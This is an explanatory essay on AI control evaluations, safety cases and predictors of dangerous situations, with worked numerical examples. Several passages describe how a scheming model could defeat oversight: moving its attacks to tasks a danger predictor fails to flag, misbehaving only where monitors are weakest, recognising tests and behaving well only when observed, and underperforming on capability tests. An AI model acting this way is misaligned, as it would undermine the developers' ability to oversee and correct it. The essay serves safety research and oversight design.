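# AI control evaluations and the case for predicting which situations are dangerous

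## What control evaluations measure and what a predictor of danger would add

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent serious harm if the model were trying to cause it. The safeguards may include limits on what the model can access, automated monitoring of its work, and human review. These evaluations belong to AI control, a young branch of AI safety research. The field starts from the fact that developers train modern AI systems rather than write them, so a developer can watch a model behave well for months and still be unable to show that its goals are good, or that it would behave the same way with more freedom and higher stakes.

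Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the company that develops the Claude models, describes a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in controlled laboratory settings. The question is what its developer could do to feel comfortable deploying it widely. Researchers call such a model "untrusted" because it could do serious harm and nobody has established that its intentions are good. Many untrusted models may be harmless, but they can look the same as harmful ones in the laboratory.

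Developers already face a version of this problem with the agents they use internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the ability to make them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without public notice, so the report covers only developers that chose to stay.

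### Capability, propensity and control

An AI agent is a model that can use tools and take a series of actions on its own. Suppose a software company gives one access to its code. The agent reads the code, writes changes, runs tests and submits its work for release. The company most fears a hidden flaw that exposes its customers' data. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the literature on safety testing, distinguishes three properties that the company could measure.

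A capability evaluation measures what a model can do if it tries. Here the testers would tell the agent to write such a flaw and help it as much as they could, because they want an upper limit on its ability. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody pushes it. The testers would give the agent normal programming jobs, leave it room to misbehave, and watch what it chose. A control evaluation measures whether the company's safeguards would hold if the agent did try to write the flaw. Grey and Segerie describe it as combining capability and propensity testing, since the testers should draw out the model's greatest ability and its worst tendencies together. In their example, a model can write code and usually behaves helpfully. A control evaluation would establish whether it could get around the limits on its access to sensitive data, and whether an emergency shutdown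 would still work if the model resisted.

The three results can support different conclusions about risk. The agent might be able to write the flaw, show no inclination to do so in thousands of ordinary jobs, and work under a review process that would miss half of such flaws. Whether the company should worry then depends on how far it trusts the agent's behavior in those jobs to predict its behavior in the next one.

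Capability and propensity are also harder to measure separately in practice than in theory. Grey and Segerie give the example of truthfulness, where a model that starts to give more true answers may have become more honest or only better informed. Similarly, an agent that never plants a flaw may lack the inclination or the skill, and a propensity test alone cannot always distinguish the two. Conversely, it is a mistake to infer intentions or real-world consequences from a capability test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the feared consequences.

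METR sorts its evidence in much the same way, into means, motive, and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions that agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place. A control evaluation mostly measures opportunity and, to a lesser extent, means.

### How testers run a control evaluation

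*AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) introduced this method, in which developers test their safeguards against a model that deliberately works to defeat them. The evaluators first choose a task, such as the routine programming jobs of the company's agent, and decide what would count as serious harm. They then finalize the safeguards. A separate group, the red team, instructs or trains the agent to attempt the harm, because a well-intentioned agent would never attempt it unprompted and an ill-intentioned one might hold back during the test.

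*Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, an essay from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind much of this work, argues that the red team should get a good deal of help. The red team can study the safeguards and the kinds of tasks the agent usually does, and it can spend a long time on its plan. It cannot see the specific cases used in the test, so the agent has to carry out the plan itself in situations that nobody has rehearsed.

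The testers measure two things. The first is the share of attempts that end in harm. In a hypothetical test where the agent makes 500 attempts and 10 of them put a flaw into a release, the safeguards fail in 2 per cent of attempts. The second is how much useful work the agent can still do, and how much money, delay and human attention the safeguards require. A company could stop every attack by rejecting everything the agent writes, but it would then have no reason to use the agent. It would have little reason to use it if an expert had to check each line by hand. One set of safeguards is better than another if it lets through less harm for the same amount of useful work, or allows more useful work for the same amount of harm.

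Control evaluations assume the worst case, so testers treat the model as if it would attempt harm whenever it could, whatever its behaviour so far. In Redwood Research's account, testers assume that the model tries consistently, plans well, knows which safeguards it faces, and coordinates with its other copies, but not that it can carry out its plan arbitrarily well. If they assumed that too, any gap in the safeguards would count as total failure and there would be nothing left to measure. They instead measure how often the agent gets past the safeguards.

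The main argument for the assumption is that safeguards that hold against such an opponent should also hold against a clumsier or better-intentioned one. Redwood Research compares the assumption to Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The assumption is also useful because nobody can reliably measure how well a model plans in secret or coordinates with its copies. A developer who could assume the model was bad at these things might, even by accident, choose whichever of several poor experiments made it look safe.

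The essay's author doubts that most of the risk lies in situations where every part of the assumption holds, because the earliest dangerous models may not be competent or coherent enough to fit it. A test designed around a perfect opponent also undervalues cheap safeguards that would work well against an imperfect one. The author would have about half of all control research make this conservative assumption, but has become less enthusiastic about it, partly because AI companies consider that much caution too costly.

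### What a good result supports

If almost no attacks get past the company's safeguards, the company can claim only that, with these safeguards and on this task, a model whose attacks are no better than the red team's would seldom succeed in doing serious harm.

A control evaluation's result applies only to the safeguards as they were when tested. Adding a tool, widening a permission, or doubling a reviewer's caseload creates a different system. The result also applies only to the tasks tested, so it doesn't cover an agent that moves from the company's web pages to its payment software. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which testers examined a system and those in which it is later used. It can occur even when the task stays the same. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that testers may put less effort into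 finding weaknesses than users collectively do after release.

The hardest condition to meet is that a developer must show its red team is competitive with the AI system at finding ways to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues require this because an attack can fail when the safeguards are strong or when the attackers are poor, and the failure looks the same either way. They concede that meeting the condition could be difficult, since no team is likely to think of everything. It becomes more difficult as models become more capable than the people who test them.

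The reason the safeguards held also matters. Grey and Segerie distinguish between hard barriers (such as a computer with no outside connection), monitoring that catches attempts, and the model's lack of skill. If a company's agent failed because it lacked skill, the company can't rely on that result for long, because the next model may have the skill. The result may hold longer if monitoring caught the attempts, but a more capable model would still need a new test.

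A good result gives no evidence about whether the agent would attempt harm. The red team supplies the hostile intent, so a benign agent and a malevolent one of equal skill would get the same score. This makes the score hard to turn into a level of risk, because risk also depends on how often the agent attempts harm, which the evaluation doesn't measure. In the invented example, the 2 per cent failure rate doesn't matter if the agent never tries. If it makes fifty independent attempts and nobody reacts to the ones that fail, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64 per cent.

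### Control among the arguments for safety

Developers can argue for a deployment with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues took the idea from other fields, including six British industries that already use safety cases, and adapted it to catastrophic risks from AI. In their version, the developer describes the whole system and its setting, names the unacceptable outcomes, and argues that each is improbable. The developer aims to show that the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period of use is below an agreed threshold, and they give 0.1 per cent as an example.

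In an argument from inability, a developer claims that the system could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even without monitoring, and supports this with capability evaluations. In an argument from control, the developer claims that the system could not cause the outcome with the existing safeguards around it, and supports this with control evaluations. In an argument from trustworthiness, the developer accepts that the system could do the harm but claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. This claim requires evidence about the system's propensities. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for other AI systems. They expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and only later on trustworthiness, as models grew more powerful.

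Control thus suits models in a middle range of capability. Anthropic describes it as suitable for models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards but cannot get around a careful developer's safeguards in a restricted environment.

Trustworthiness would be the most convenient argument, because a company with a trustworthy agent could drop most of its safeguards. It is also the argument most vulnerable to unexpected behaviour. Besides distribution shift, Clymer and colleagues worry about "black swans", inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour and are rare enough to be missing from the tests but common enough to turn up in use. They also worry that a model might fake good behaviour while it waits for a better opportunity to misbehave, especially if it can recognise a test.

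For this reason several proposals treat control as a backstop. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* describes two lines of defence against "schemers", models that conceal their aims and work against safety measures. Alignment means making sure that the model is not scheming, while control means making sure that it could not succeed even if it were, so a catastrophe would require both to fail. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) likewise recommends that American defence, intelligence and standards agencies run control evaluations to learn what would happen if tests for scheming failed to catch an unreliable model.

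A real safety argument usually mixes these kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends a list of numbered claims about the risk that the company's own models might misuse their access inside an organisation. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning much ability to undermine oversight undetected. This is an argument from inability. Another claim, about trustworthiness, is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and is still unknown to the company. The claims about mitigation, that people or safeguards would probably stop the harm in time, serve as the control argument.

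Anthropic considers harm "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. That case is the closest to the worst-case assumption, and there Anthropic relies more on its belief that the model is not pervasively misaligned than on its safeguards. It also lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

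Outsiders have been able to check the argument only partially. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They state that the review contains no redactions and that their conclusions did not change while Anthropic looked it over.

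### A predictor of dangerous situations

If a model is misaligned only in some contexts, a control evaluation cannot identify which ones, because it holds the situation fixed and varies the attack. One could also compare situations and try to predict which are dangerous.

A predictive model of situation safety, or predictor for short, would take a situation as input and estimate how likely serious harm is. The situation is everything that surrounds a model's action: the task, the instructions, the tools and permissions, the information available to the model, and the oversight it works under. The predictor might be a statistical formula, another AI model, or a panel of experts with a checklist. Unlike a monitor, which examines what the agent writes or does, a predictor can give its estimate before the agent has done anything.

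*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes K_relevant, the behaviours and capabilities that matter in the contexts under assessment, from K_assessed, those that evaluation has adequately characterised. Anything in K_relevant but outside K_assessed is uncertain, though not necessarily dangerous. Testers can shrink this gap by testing more. A predictor would instead use tested situations to draw inferences about untested ones, and it would be useful only to the extent that those inferences were sound.

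"How likely is serious harm?" combines two questions, and a predictor can have a separate output for each. One is harm potential, which is how much damage the model could do in a situation if it tried. A company's agent has small harm potential when it corrects spelling in the public documentation, but the same agent has large harm potential when it holds the credentials for the release system. An engineer can estimate much of this from the agent's permissions, tools and capability test results without judging its character, so the estimate is compatible with the worst-case assumption.

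Attempt probability is the model's propensity to do harm in a given situation, expressed as the chance that it tries. The evidence for it has to come from how models behave. Using it means giving up part of the worst-case assumption, which in effect sets the attempt probability to one everywhere. It also brings in the weaknesses of the trustworthiness argument. The estimate may fail in unfamiliar situations, and a model with harmful aims has strong reason to behave well wherever its developers collect their data.

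A single danger score would hide the difference between harm potential and attempt probability. An agent that makes nightly backups with full administrator rights has a high harm potential but perhaps a very low attempt probability. An agent stuck on an impossible exercise in a sealed test environment may be quite likely to cheat but has almost nothing to damage. The company would take rights away from the backup agent but rewrite the exercise for the other. An estimate of expected harm should combine both outputs with the failure rate of the safeguards, but errors in the two outputs have different consequences. If the company overestimates harm potential, it wastes some effort on protection. If it underestimates attempt probability and relaxes its safeguards as a result, it may remove safeguards it needs.

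A predictor of danger would be useful partly because applying the worst-case assumption everywhere takes too much reviewing. A company that treats every spelling correction as a possible attack will run out of reviewers, and a ranking of situations by danger would let it assign them to the most dangerous ones. A predictor would also help because safeguards are imperfect. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, warns that existing controls may be inadequate even while a system is still under evaluation, when testers sometimes deliberately relax selected safeguards to see behaviour they would suppress. Anthropic adds that a monitor's failures might cluster in the episodes in which the model behaves maliciously, so a good average record could mislead. If some situations are both dangerous and recognisable in advance, a developer can keep an untrusted model out of them, which leaves less for the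 safeguards to catch.

No published study appears to have combined a control evaluation with a tested predictor of this kind. The case for combining them draws on separate lines of research, mostly done for other purposes.

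## Theory: how prediction could reduce the load on safeguards

The expected harm in a situation depends on how likely the model is to attempt harm, how often the safeguards fail when it does, and how much damage follows:

*expected harm = attempt probability × failure rate of the safeguards × harm potential*

Suppose a task gives a company's agent access to a customer database. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent tries to leak the data, the safeguards miss one leak in ten, and a leak would cost £5 million, the expected harm of the task is £500.

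A control evaluation estimates the failure rate, with the attempt probability set to one. If the red team finds attacks at least as well as the model would, the measured rate is an upper limit for the tested tasks. A predictor would estimate the other two quantities.

The main arguments in a safety case each address one of these quantities. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, a company can argue that the harm potential is near zero (inability), that the failure rate is near zero (control), or that the attempt probability is near zero (trustworthiness). Because the quantities multiply, halving the damage an agent could do reduces risk as much as halving the failure rate of its safeguards.

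That is useful because nobody knows the failure rate precisely. Redwood Research guesses that when a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1 per cent, the true chance is more like 5 to 20 per cent, because the evaluation may have gone wrong.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can yet soundly quantify the risk of loss of control inside an AI developer. They define loss of control as a state where people can no longer constrain, check, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Analysts of cyber-attacks can break an attack into standard steps and estimate each one from decades of records. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps and no catastrophe on record, and propensity tests are too immature to make up for this.

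This objection is strongest against claims about the absolute level of risk. A company deciding where to put its reviewers needs only a ranking of its tasks. But Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank even the hazards they had found, because a ranking based on public information would have looked more precise than it was. They leave the ranking to developers, who have records of incidents and reviews.

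### A worked example

A fairly good predictor could save human attention. Suppose a company gives its agent 1,000,000 tasks, of which 1,000 are dangerous, meaning that the agent could do serious harm if it tried. It tries in 1 per cent of the dangerous tasks, or ten. Strong safeguards miss 10 per cent of attempts and light ones miss 50 per cent, but the strong ones need a lot of human attention.

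The predictor flags 95 per cent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, which comes to 950 dangerous tasks and 49,950 harmless ones, or 50,900 in all. The company puts the strong safeguards on the flagged tasks and the light ones on everything else. On average, 9.5 of the ten attempts fall in flagged tasks, where 0.95 get through, and 0.5 fall in unflagged tasks, where 0.25 get through.

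| Where the strong safeguards apply | Tasks under strong safeguards | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| Flagged tasks only | 50,900 | 1.2 |
| The same number of tasks, picked at random | 50,900 | 4.8 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 5.0 |

The predictor lets the company review only about a twentieth of the tasks and still get most of the protection that strong safeguards on every task would provide. Reviewing a random twentieth would provide very little protection, because those tasks would contain only about a twentieth of the attempts.

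The result depends heavily on what share of dangerous tasks the predictor catches. If it catches 80 per cent, 1.8 attempts get through, and if it catches 50 per cent, 3.0 do. False alarms only raise the cost of review. If the predictor wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the harmless tasks, the company would have to review about 200,000 tasks closely, but still only 1.2 attempts would get through.

Most flags are still false alarms. Only 1.9 per cent of the flagged tasks are dangerous, and only about one in 5,400 contains an attempt. This is because dangerous tasks are so rare that 5 per cent of the harmless ones outnumber them fifty to one. A flag is still informative, since a flagged task is about 350 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one. It is a good reason to look closely at the task, but very weak evidence that the agent has done anything wrong.

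Reviewers who find nothing in thousands of flagged tasks may get bored and check less carefully. If that doubled the rate at which the strong safeguards miss attempts, about 2.2 attempts would get through instead of 1.2.

The attempt rate of 1 per cent does not affect the comparison. Under the worst-case assumption, the agent would attempt harm in all 1,000 dangerous tasks. Then 100 attempts would get through with strong safeguards everywhere, 120 with strong safeguards on flagged tasks, and 480 with strong safeguards on random tasks, the same proportions as before. A predictor that recognises dangerous tasks, but cannot tell whether the agent will attempt harm, can therefore be useful to a company that assumes the worst about its agent's intentions.

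### When attempts move to unflagged tasks

So far the attempts fall evenly across the dangerous tasks, but an agent that wanted to succeed would avoid that if it could. The predictor missed 50 dangerous tasks, more than enough for all ten attempts. If the agent can identify those tasks and makes all its attempts there, it faces only the light safeguards and 5.0 attempts get through, which erases the whole gain from prediction. The company would have done slightly better picking tasks at random, because the agent can't anticipate a random draw. If the agent could move only half of its attempts to the missed tasks, 3.1 would get through.

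Fewer attempts succeed if the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches one, which is why Redwood Research counts catching a model in the act as a success. If the company notices every failed attempt, an agent that spreads its attempts gets about 0.14 through on average before the shutdown, and an agent that moves them gets about 1.0 through. Both numbers are lower than they would be without the shutdown, but the ratio between them rises from about four to about seven.

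A somewhat better predictor would not solve the problem. If it caught 98 per cent of dangerous tasks, it would still miss 20, and the agent needs only ten. The damage starts to fall once the predictor misses fewer tasks than the agent has attempts. At 99.5 per cent it misses five, so five of the ten attempts face the strong safeguards, and 3.0 of the ten get through in total.

It is uncertain whether a real model could do this. Redwood Research gives reasons to think models will know a lot about their surroundings: they may have read public accounts of their developer's safety measures, developers may train them on facts about the organisation so that they work better, and some safeguards are visible to them as they work. But Redwood Research also points out that a model has little chance to practise, may not survive a failed attempt, and can't be sure whether an inviting opportunity is real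 or a test. To move all its attempts, an agent would have to know what the predictor flags and where it makes mistakes, and the company itself doesn't know where those mistakes are.

### Why averages mislead

The formula for expected harm applies to one situation at a time. A company that averages each quantity over all its tasks and then multiplies the averages will get the wrong answer.

Suppose again that all 1,000 dangerous tasks have strong safeguards, but that the 10 per cent failure rate is an average. The safeguards miss 5 per cent of attempts in 900 of the tasks and 55 per cent in the other 100. Multiplying ten attempts by the average failure rate gives 1.0 successful attempt. But if all ten attempts fall in the 100 badly guarded tasks, 5.5 get through on average. The product is too low by a factor of more than five, even though the average attempt rate and the average failure rate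 are both correct. This is because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which here measures how far attempts concentrate where safeguards are weak.

A scheming model would deliberately misbehave where safeguards are weakest, but misbehavior and weak safeguards could also coincide without scheming. An unusual task with unfamiliar tools might make a model more likely to misbehave and also make a monitor tuned on ordinary work less reliable. The potential for harm can also be greatest where safeguards are weakest, if the tasks with the widest permissions are the ones that reviewers understand least.

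The error can also occur within the safeguards. Two layers that each miss 10 per cent of attempts will together miss 1 per cent if they fail independently, but 10 per cent if both fail completely on the same one day in ten and work perfectly otherwise.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how layers of safeguards could start failing together in an ordinary company. Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, drop monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the agent's output grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety. A new model can have a similar effect overnight if the monitors are still designed for the old one. The team worked from public documents and has not confirmed that this happens at any developer. If it does, the failure rate from an earlier control evaluation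 may no longer be accurate for any task.

A company that wanted to combine a predictor with a control evaluation would therefore need a failure rate for each kind of situation the predictor distinguishes, not just one overall rate.

### Predicting harm potential with hazard analysis

A deceptive model can distort an estimate of attempt probability much more easily than an estimate of harm potential. Evidence about attempts comes from the model's behaviour, which the model can fake. For example, a model could create a gap in the predictor by behaving well in one kind of task until the company stopped flagging tasks of that kind. Harm potential depends mostly on things outside the model, such as how many customer records a database contains, and good behaviour doesn't change these.

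If the company flags tasks by how much harm they could lead to, an agent that avoids the flagged tasks can mostly cause only smaller harms, except on tasks that the company's analysts have misjudged. The analysts can misjudge fewer tasks by working systematically, and safety engineers have methods for doing this.

One such method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and car manufacturing. STPA assumes that a system is safe as long as something keeps it within certain limits, and that accidents happen when that control is inadequate, whereas older methods look for a component that might break. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) stress in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that such accidents can happen while every part, including the AI, works exactly as its makers intended.

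Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to valuable code. The analysis has four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses that the company could not accept, and then the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius listed six losses, including stolen intellectual property and legal violations, and worked with a list of 18 hazards.
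2. They draw a map of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. The map includes people and teams as well as software.
3. They go through the commands and ask how each could be unsafe. A command might be missing when someone needs it, might itself cause harm, might come at the wrong time, or might last too long or too short a time.
4. They look for the causes of each unsafe command.

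The order to shut the agent down, for example, is unsafe if it comes too late. Mylius traces one possible delay to security staff who lack the authority to overrule research managers under commercial pressure. Carlucci and colleagues, who applied STPA to a coding agent, also found that shutdown could come too late, which they attribute to slow decision procedures and to warnings that wait in a queue. A test of the model alone would not reveal these causes. They affect harm potential because an agent can do more damage if stopping it takes six hours instead of a minute.

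STPA also fits the worst-case assumption well. It defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions. Analysts can treat the model's hostility as one of those conditions, so they don't need to estimate how likely it is. Not every safety engineering method fits this well. Carlucci and colleagues found the gradual weakening of safeguards with a different technique, which assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. They warn that this assumption fails if an agent deliberately adapts its behaviour to escape monitoring.

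To use the method as a basis for a predictor, someone would still have to turn its qualitative list of hazards and causes into a score, and different analysts would produce different lists. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not address alignment, and they leave open whether it would work for AI with general abilities at or above human level.

There is little evidence on how well STPA anticipates real failures of AI systems, since neither Mylius nor Carlucci's team compared the hazards they identified with later events. The closest evidence Mylius reports is from a trial at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google says that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is promising, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, and the trial covered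 software that could not deliberately conceal its faults, as an AI system might.

A deceptive model could also distort estimates of how much harm it can do. These estimates depend partly on the model's skills, and it could deliberately do badly when developers test them. Redwood Research suggests training the model directly on the skill being tested to make it harder for the model to hold back, but warns that this can overstate the model's ability by teaching it something new. Permissions also change after the analysis, and a model far more capable than its analysts might find a way to do harm that they had not identified.

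### "Predictable AI" and the valid operating range

The Predictable AI research programme makes a more general case for prediction. In *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhou, Casares and colleagues define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate the important outcomes of using AI systems, such as whether a system will perform well or act safely. Their main example is six self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 per cent of journeys. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. For two others, neither feature is enough to predict success. Passengers can use the first two quite safely if they check the route for one and the weather for the other, but they cannot tell in advance which trips in the other two will fail.

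Zhou and colleagues define a system's valid operating range, or validity envelope, as the conditions in which it predictably works. Formally, it is the largest set of situations in which the average outcome is at least as good as some chosen level and the predictor's average error is no larger than another chosen level. The system's owner uses the system inside this range and rejects tasks outside it. The range depends on the predictor as well as the system, since a better predictor may find a pattern that a simple one misses.

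They therefore conclude that developers should prioritize predictability over performance. On this view, a mediocre system whose failures its users can foresee may be worth more than a better one that fails without warning. They accept that performance still matters, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, and they want a good balance between the two.

Their examples show that prediction can work for ordinary performance. In one, researchers trained a small predictor to estimate whether versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, would succeed at cleaning data. By rejecting tasks with a predicted chance of success below 1 per cent, they avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2 per cent on all tasks to 69.2 per cent on those that remained.

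Another predictor rated test questions on 18 scales of difficulty and forecast how 15 language models would do on them. Given one success and one failure, it gave the success a higher probability 84 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent on kinds of task absent from its training data. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual results rose from 1.1 to only 2.2 percentage points on the new kinds of task.

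People do worse than these programs. In experiments that Zhou and colleagues describe, ordinary users judged an AI as they would a person, so they distrusted it after one mistake on an easy question and trusted it too much after one success on a hard one. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the same as someone would get by answering "50 per cent" every time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (one or zero).

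These results are far from showing that danger can be predicted. The systems in the examples failed because the tasks were too hard for them, and they had no incentive to fail where the predictor was weak. The failures were also common, so the researchers had plenty of examples to learn from. Zhou and colleagues say that modelling rare events takes more than extrapolating an average.

The worked example shows how easily someone who compares predictors of danger by their average score could choose the wrong one. A forecaster who knew nothing about any particular task, and gave every task the same 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, would have a Brier score of 0.000999. The company's predictor would score 0.000982 if it gave flagged and unflagged tasks their correct probabilities. That is less than 2 per cent better, yet the predictor cuts successful attempts from 4.8 to 1.2.

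A valid operating range has the same weakness. Suppose the company requires at least 99.99 per cent of the tasks in the range to end without serious harm. The unflagged tasks easily meet this requirement when 0.25 attempts get through. They still meet it after the agent has moved all ten attempts to unflagged tasks and 5.0 get through, although the harm is twenty times greater. The definition allows the company to give a catastrophe a very large weight in the average, but the result would then depend on a few events, most of which have never happened.

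Zhou and colleagues also consider letting a system predict its own success. This works reasonably well for some language models, but they warn that it gives the system conflicting goals and may encourage deception. It would be of little use for an untrusted model, since the model's forecasts might be dishonest.

### The reply from the worst case

Researchers who prefer the worst-case assumption can accept most of this and still think that a company should not rely on a predictor. Redwood Research compares an untrusted model to a company's staff. A firm that takes security seriously assumes that some employees may be compromised and arranges its systems so that they can't do much damage, rather than trying to work out which ones a rival has bribed. The firm then only has to reason about what people could do, which is easier to establish than what they intend. Estimating the probability of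 an attempt would require reasoning about intentions again.

Another argument is that prediction could make it harder for regulators to check a developer. Redwood Research originally hoped that regulators could name one test that would be enough to show safety and hard to manipulate. A predictor adds choices to argue about, including which data to use, which features count, and where to set the threshold for a flag. A developer under commercial pressure could make each of these choices in its own favour without lying.

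The same essay makes some concessions that help the case for prediction. It accepts that every plan has to stop being cautious somewhere, and that the worst-case assumption can require an implausibly clever opponent. In one study, the researchers needed a long computation on specialised hardware to find the best rate of attack, and Redwood Research calls it basically absurd to think that the AI could do the same in its head. The essay recommends putting most of the effort into the conservative assumptions, then using judgement to give some extra weight to techniques that take little effort and that those assumptions undervalue. A predictor of attempts seems to be one of these techniques.

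The case for prediction also depends on what companies will do in practice. The essay, written in January 2025, says that if AI surpasses human abilities within five years, it is more likely than not that no leading company will carry out a plan clearly shown to keep catastrophic risk below 1 per cent a year. If that is right, companies will ration their safeguards with or without a predictor, and rationing them by a poor method may be worse than rationing them by an imperfect forecast.

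The strength of the reply therefore depends on which safeguards the company would otherwise have used. With light safeguards everywhere, 5.0 attempts would have got through. Adding strong safeguards to the flagged tasks lowers that number to 1.2 if the agent can't find the gaps and leaves it at 5.0 if it can, so the company has little to lose except the time spent on extra reviewing. With strong safeguards everywhere, 1.0 would have got through. Relaxing them on the unflagged tasks saves 95 per cent of the close reviewing but raises the number to between 1.2 and 5.0, so the company would need good evidence that its agent can't find the gaps. A control evaluation could provide some if the red team chose the tasks as well as the attacks.

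## Theory: what behaviour in safe situations says about dangerous ones

A predictor of attempts has to learn almost entirely from situations where the model could do little damage, because no careful developer would give an untrusted model a real chance to cause a disaster as a test. The predictor therefore has to extrapolate from safe situations to dangerous ones. The main objection is that a capable model may notice when real harm is impossible, and behave well for that reason.

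### The safe-to-dangerous shift

*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this difficulty is built into testing itself:

1. Before developers deploy a model that might be scheming, they usually test it for evidence that it won't do anything catastrophic.
2. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model can't reliably tell tests from real use.
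3. A test of an untrusted model has to be safe, so the testers limit how much harm the model can do.
4. A useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world, and the model could misuse that power.
5. A test therefore always differs from a dangerous deployment in at least one way, and a sufficiently intelligent model could use that difference to work out which one it is in.

Suppose the company wants to know whether its agent would leak the customer database. The testers can fill a test database with very convincing invented customers. They can't give the agent both real customer data and a working route to the outside world, because a leak during the test would then expose that data.

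The essay mostly treats situations as either safe or dangerous, but says that danger is a matter of degree in practice. An agent that corrects spelling can do about as little harm in use as in a test, so its test record should be a fairly good guide to how it behaves in use. The gap between test and use is widest for tasks where an agent could do a lot of harm, and those are the tasks where the company most needs a forecast.

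A model could exploit the difference between safe and dangerous situations without being good at spotting tests. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising that one is being tested, from deployment awareness, which is recognising that the situation is real and one's actions matter. A misaligned model could pass every test if it behaved well by default and misbehaved only when it was confident the situation was real. Even a model that mistakes most tests for real work might recognise a few real situations as real.

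### What a clean record is worth

Bayes's rule shows how much depends on whether the model can recognise tests. Suppose the company starts with a 10 per cent chance that its agent is hostile. A hostile agent slips, by doing something that gives it away, in a share *s* of tests, and a well-intentioned agent never slips. After *n* independent tests without a slip, the chance that the agent is hostile is:

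*0.1 × (1 − s)ⁿ / (0.1 × (1 − s)ⁿ + 0.9)*

If a hostile agent slips in 1 per cent of tests, its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a slip is about 4 in 100,000. A clean record then cuts the chance of hostility from 10 per cent to about 5 in a million. If a hostile agent recognises every test, *s* is zero. Hostile and well-intentioned agents then produce the same record, so the chance of hostility stays at 10 per cent however many tests the company runs.

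| What the company assumes about a hostile agent | Chance that the agent is hostile after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| It slips in 1 per cent of tests | 5 in a million |
| There is a 10 per cent chance that it recognises every test; otherwise it slips in 1 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| It recognises 99 per cent of tests and slips in 1 per cent of the rest | 9.1 per cent |
| It recognises every test | 10 per cent |

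The company doesn't know which row applies to it. Even a 10 per cent chance that a hostile agent would recognise every test keeps the result from falling below about 1.1 per cent, however many clean tests the company runs. Only evidence about how well the agent recognises tests could lower that limit.

These differences affect the estimate of risk. In the earlier database example, the chance of a leak was 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm was £500. The company could have reached the 1 in 1,000 from a 10 per cent chance that the agent was hostile and a guess that a hostile agent would leak the data in 1 per cent of such tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the expected harm is still £500 if a hostile agent would recognise every test and behave well, but only about 2 pence if it would have a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving in each.

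A clean record can also be uninformative without any deception. If the agent would misbehave only in a context the tests didn't cover, *s* is again zero. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but a thousand variations on one scenario may reveal little more than a single test of it.

### How well models recognise tests

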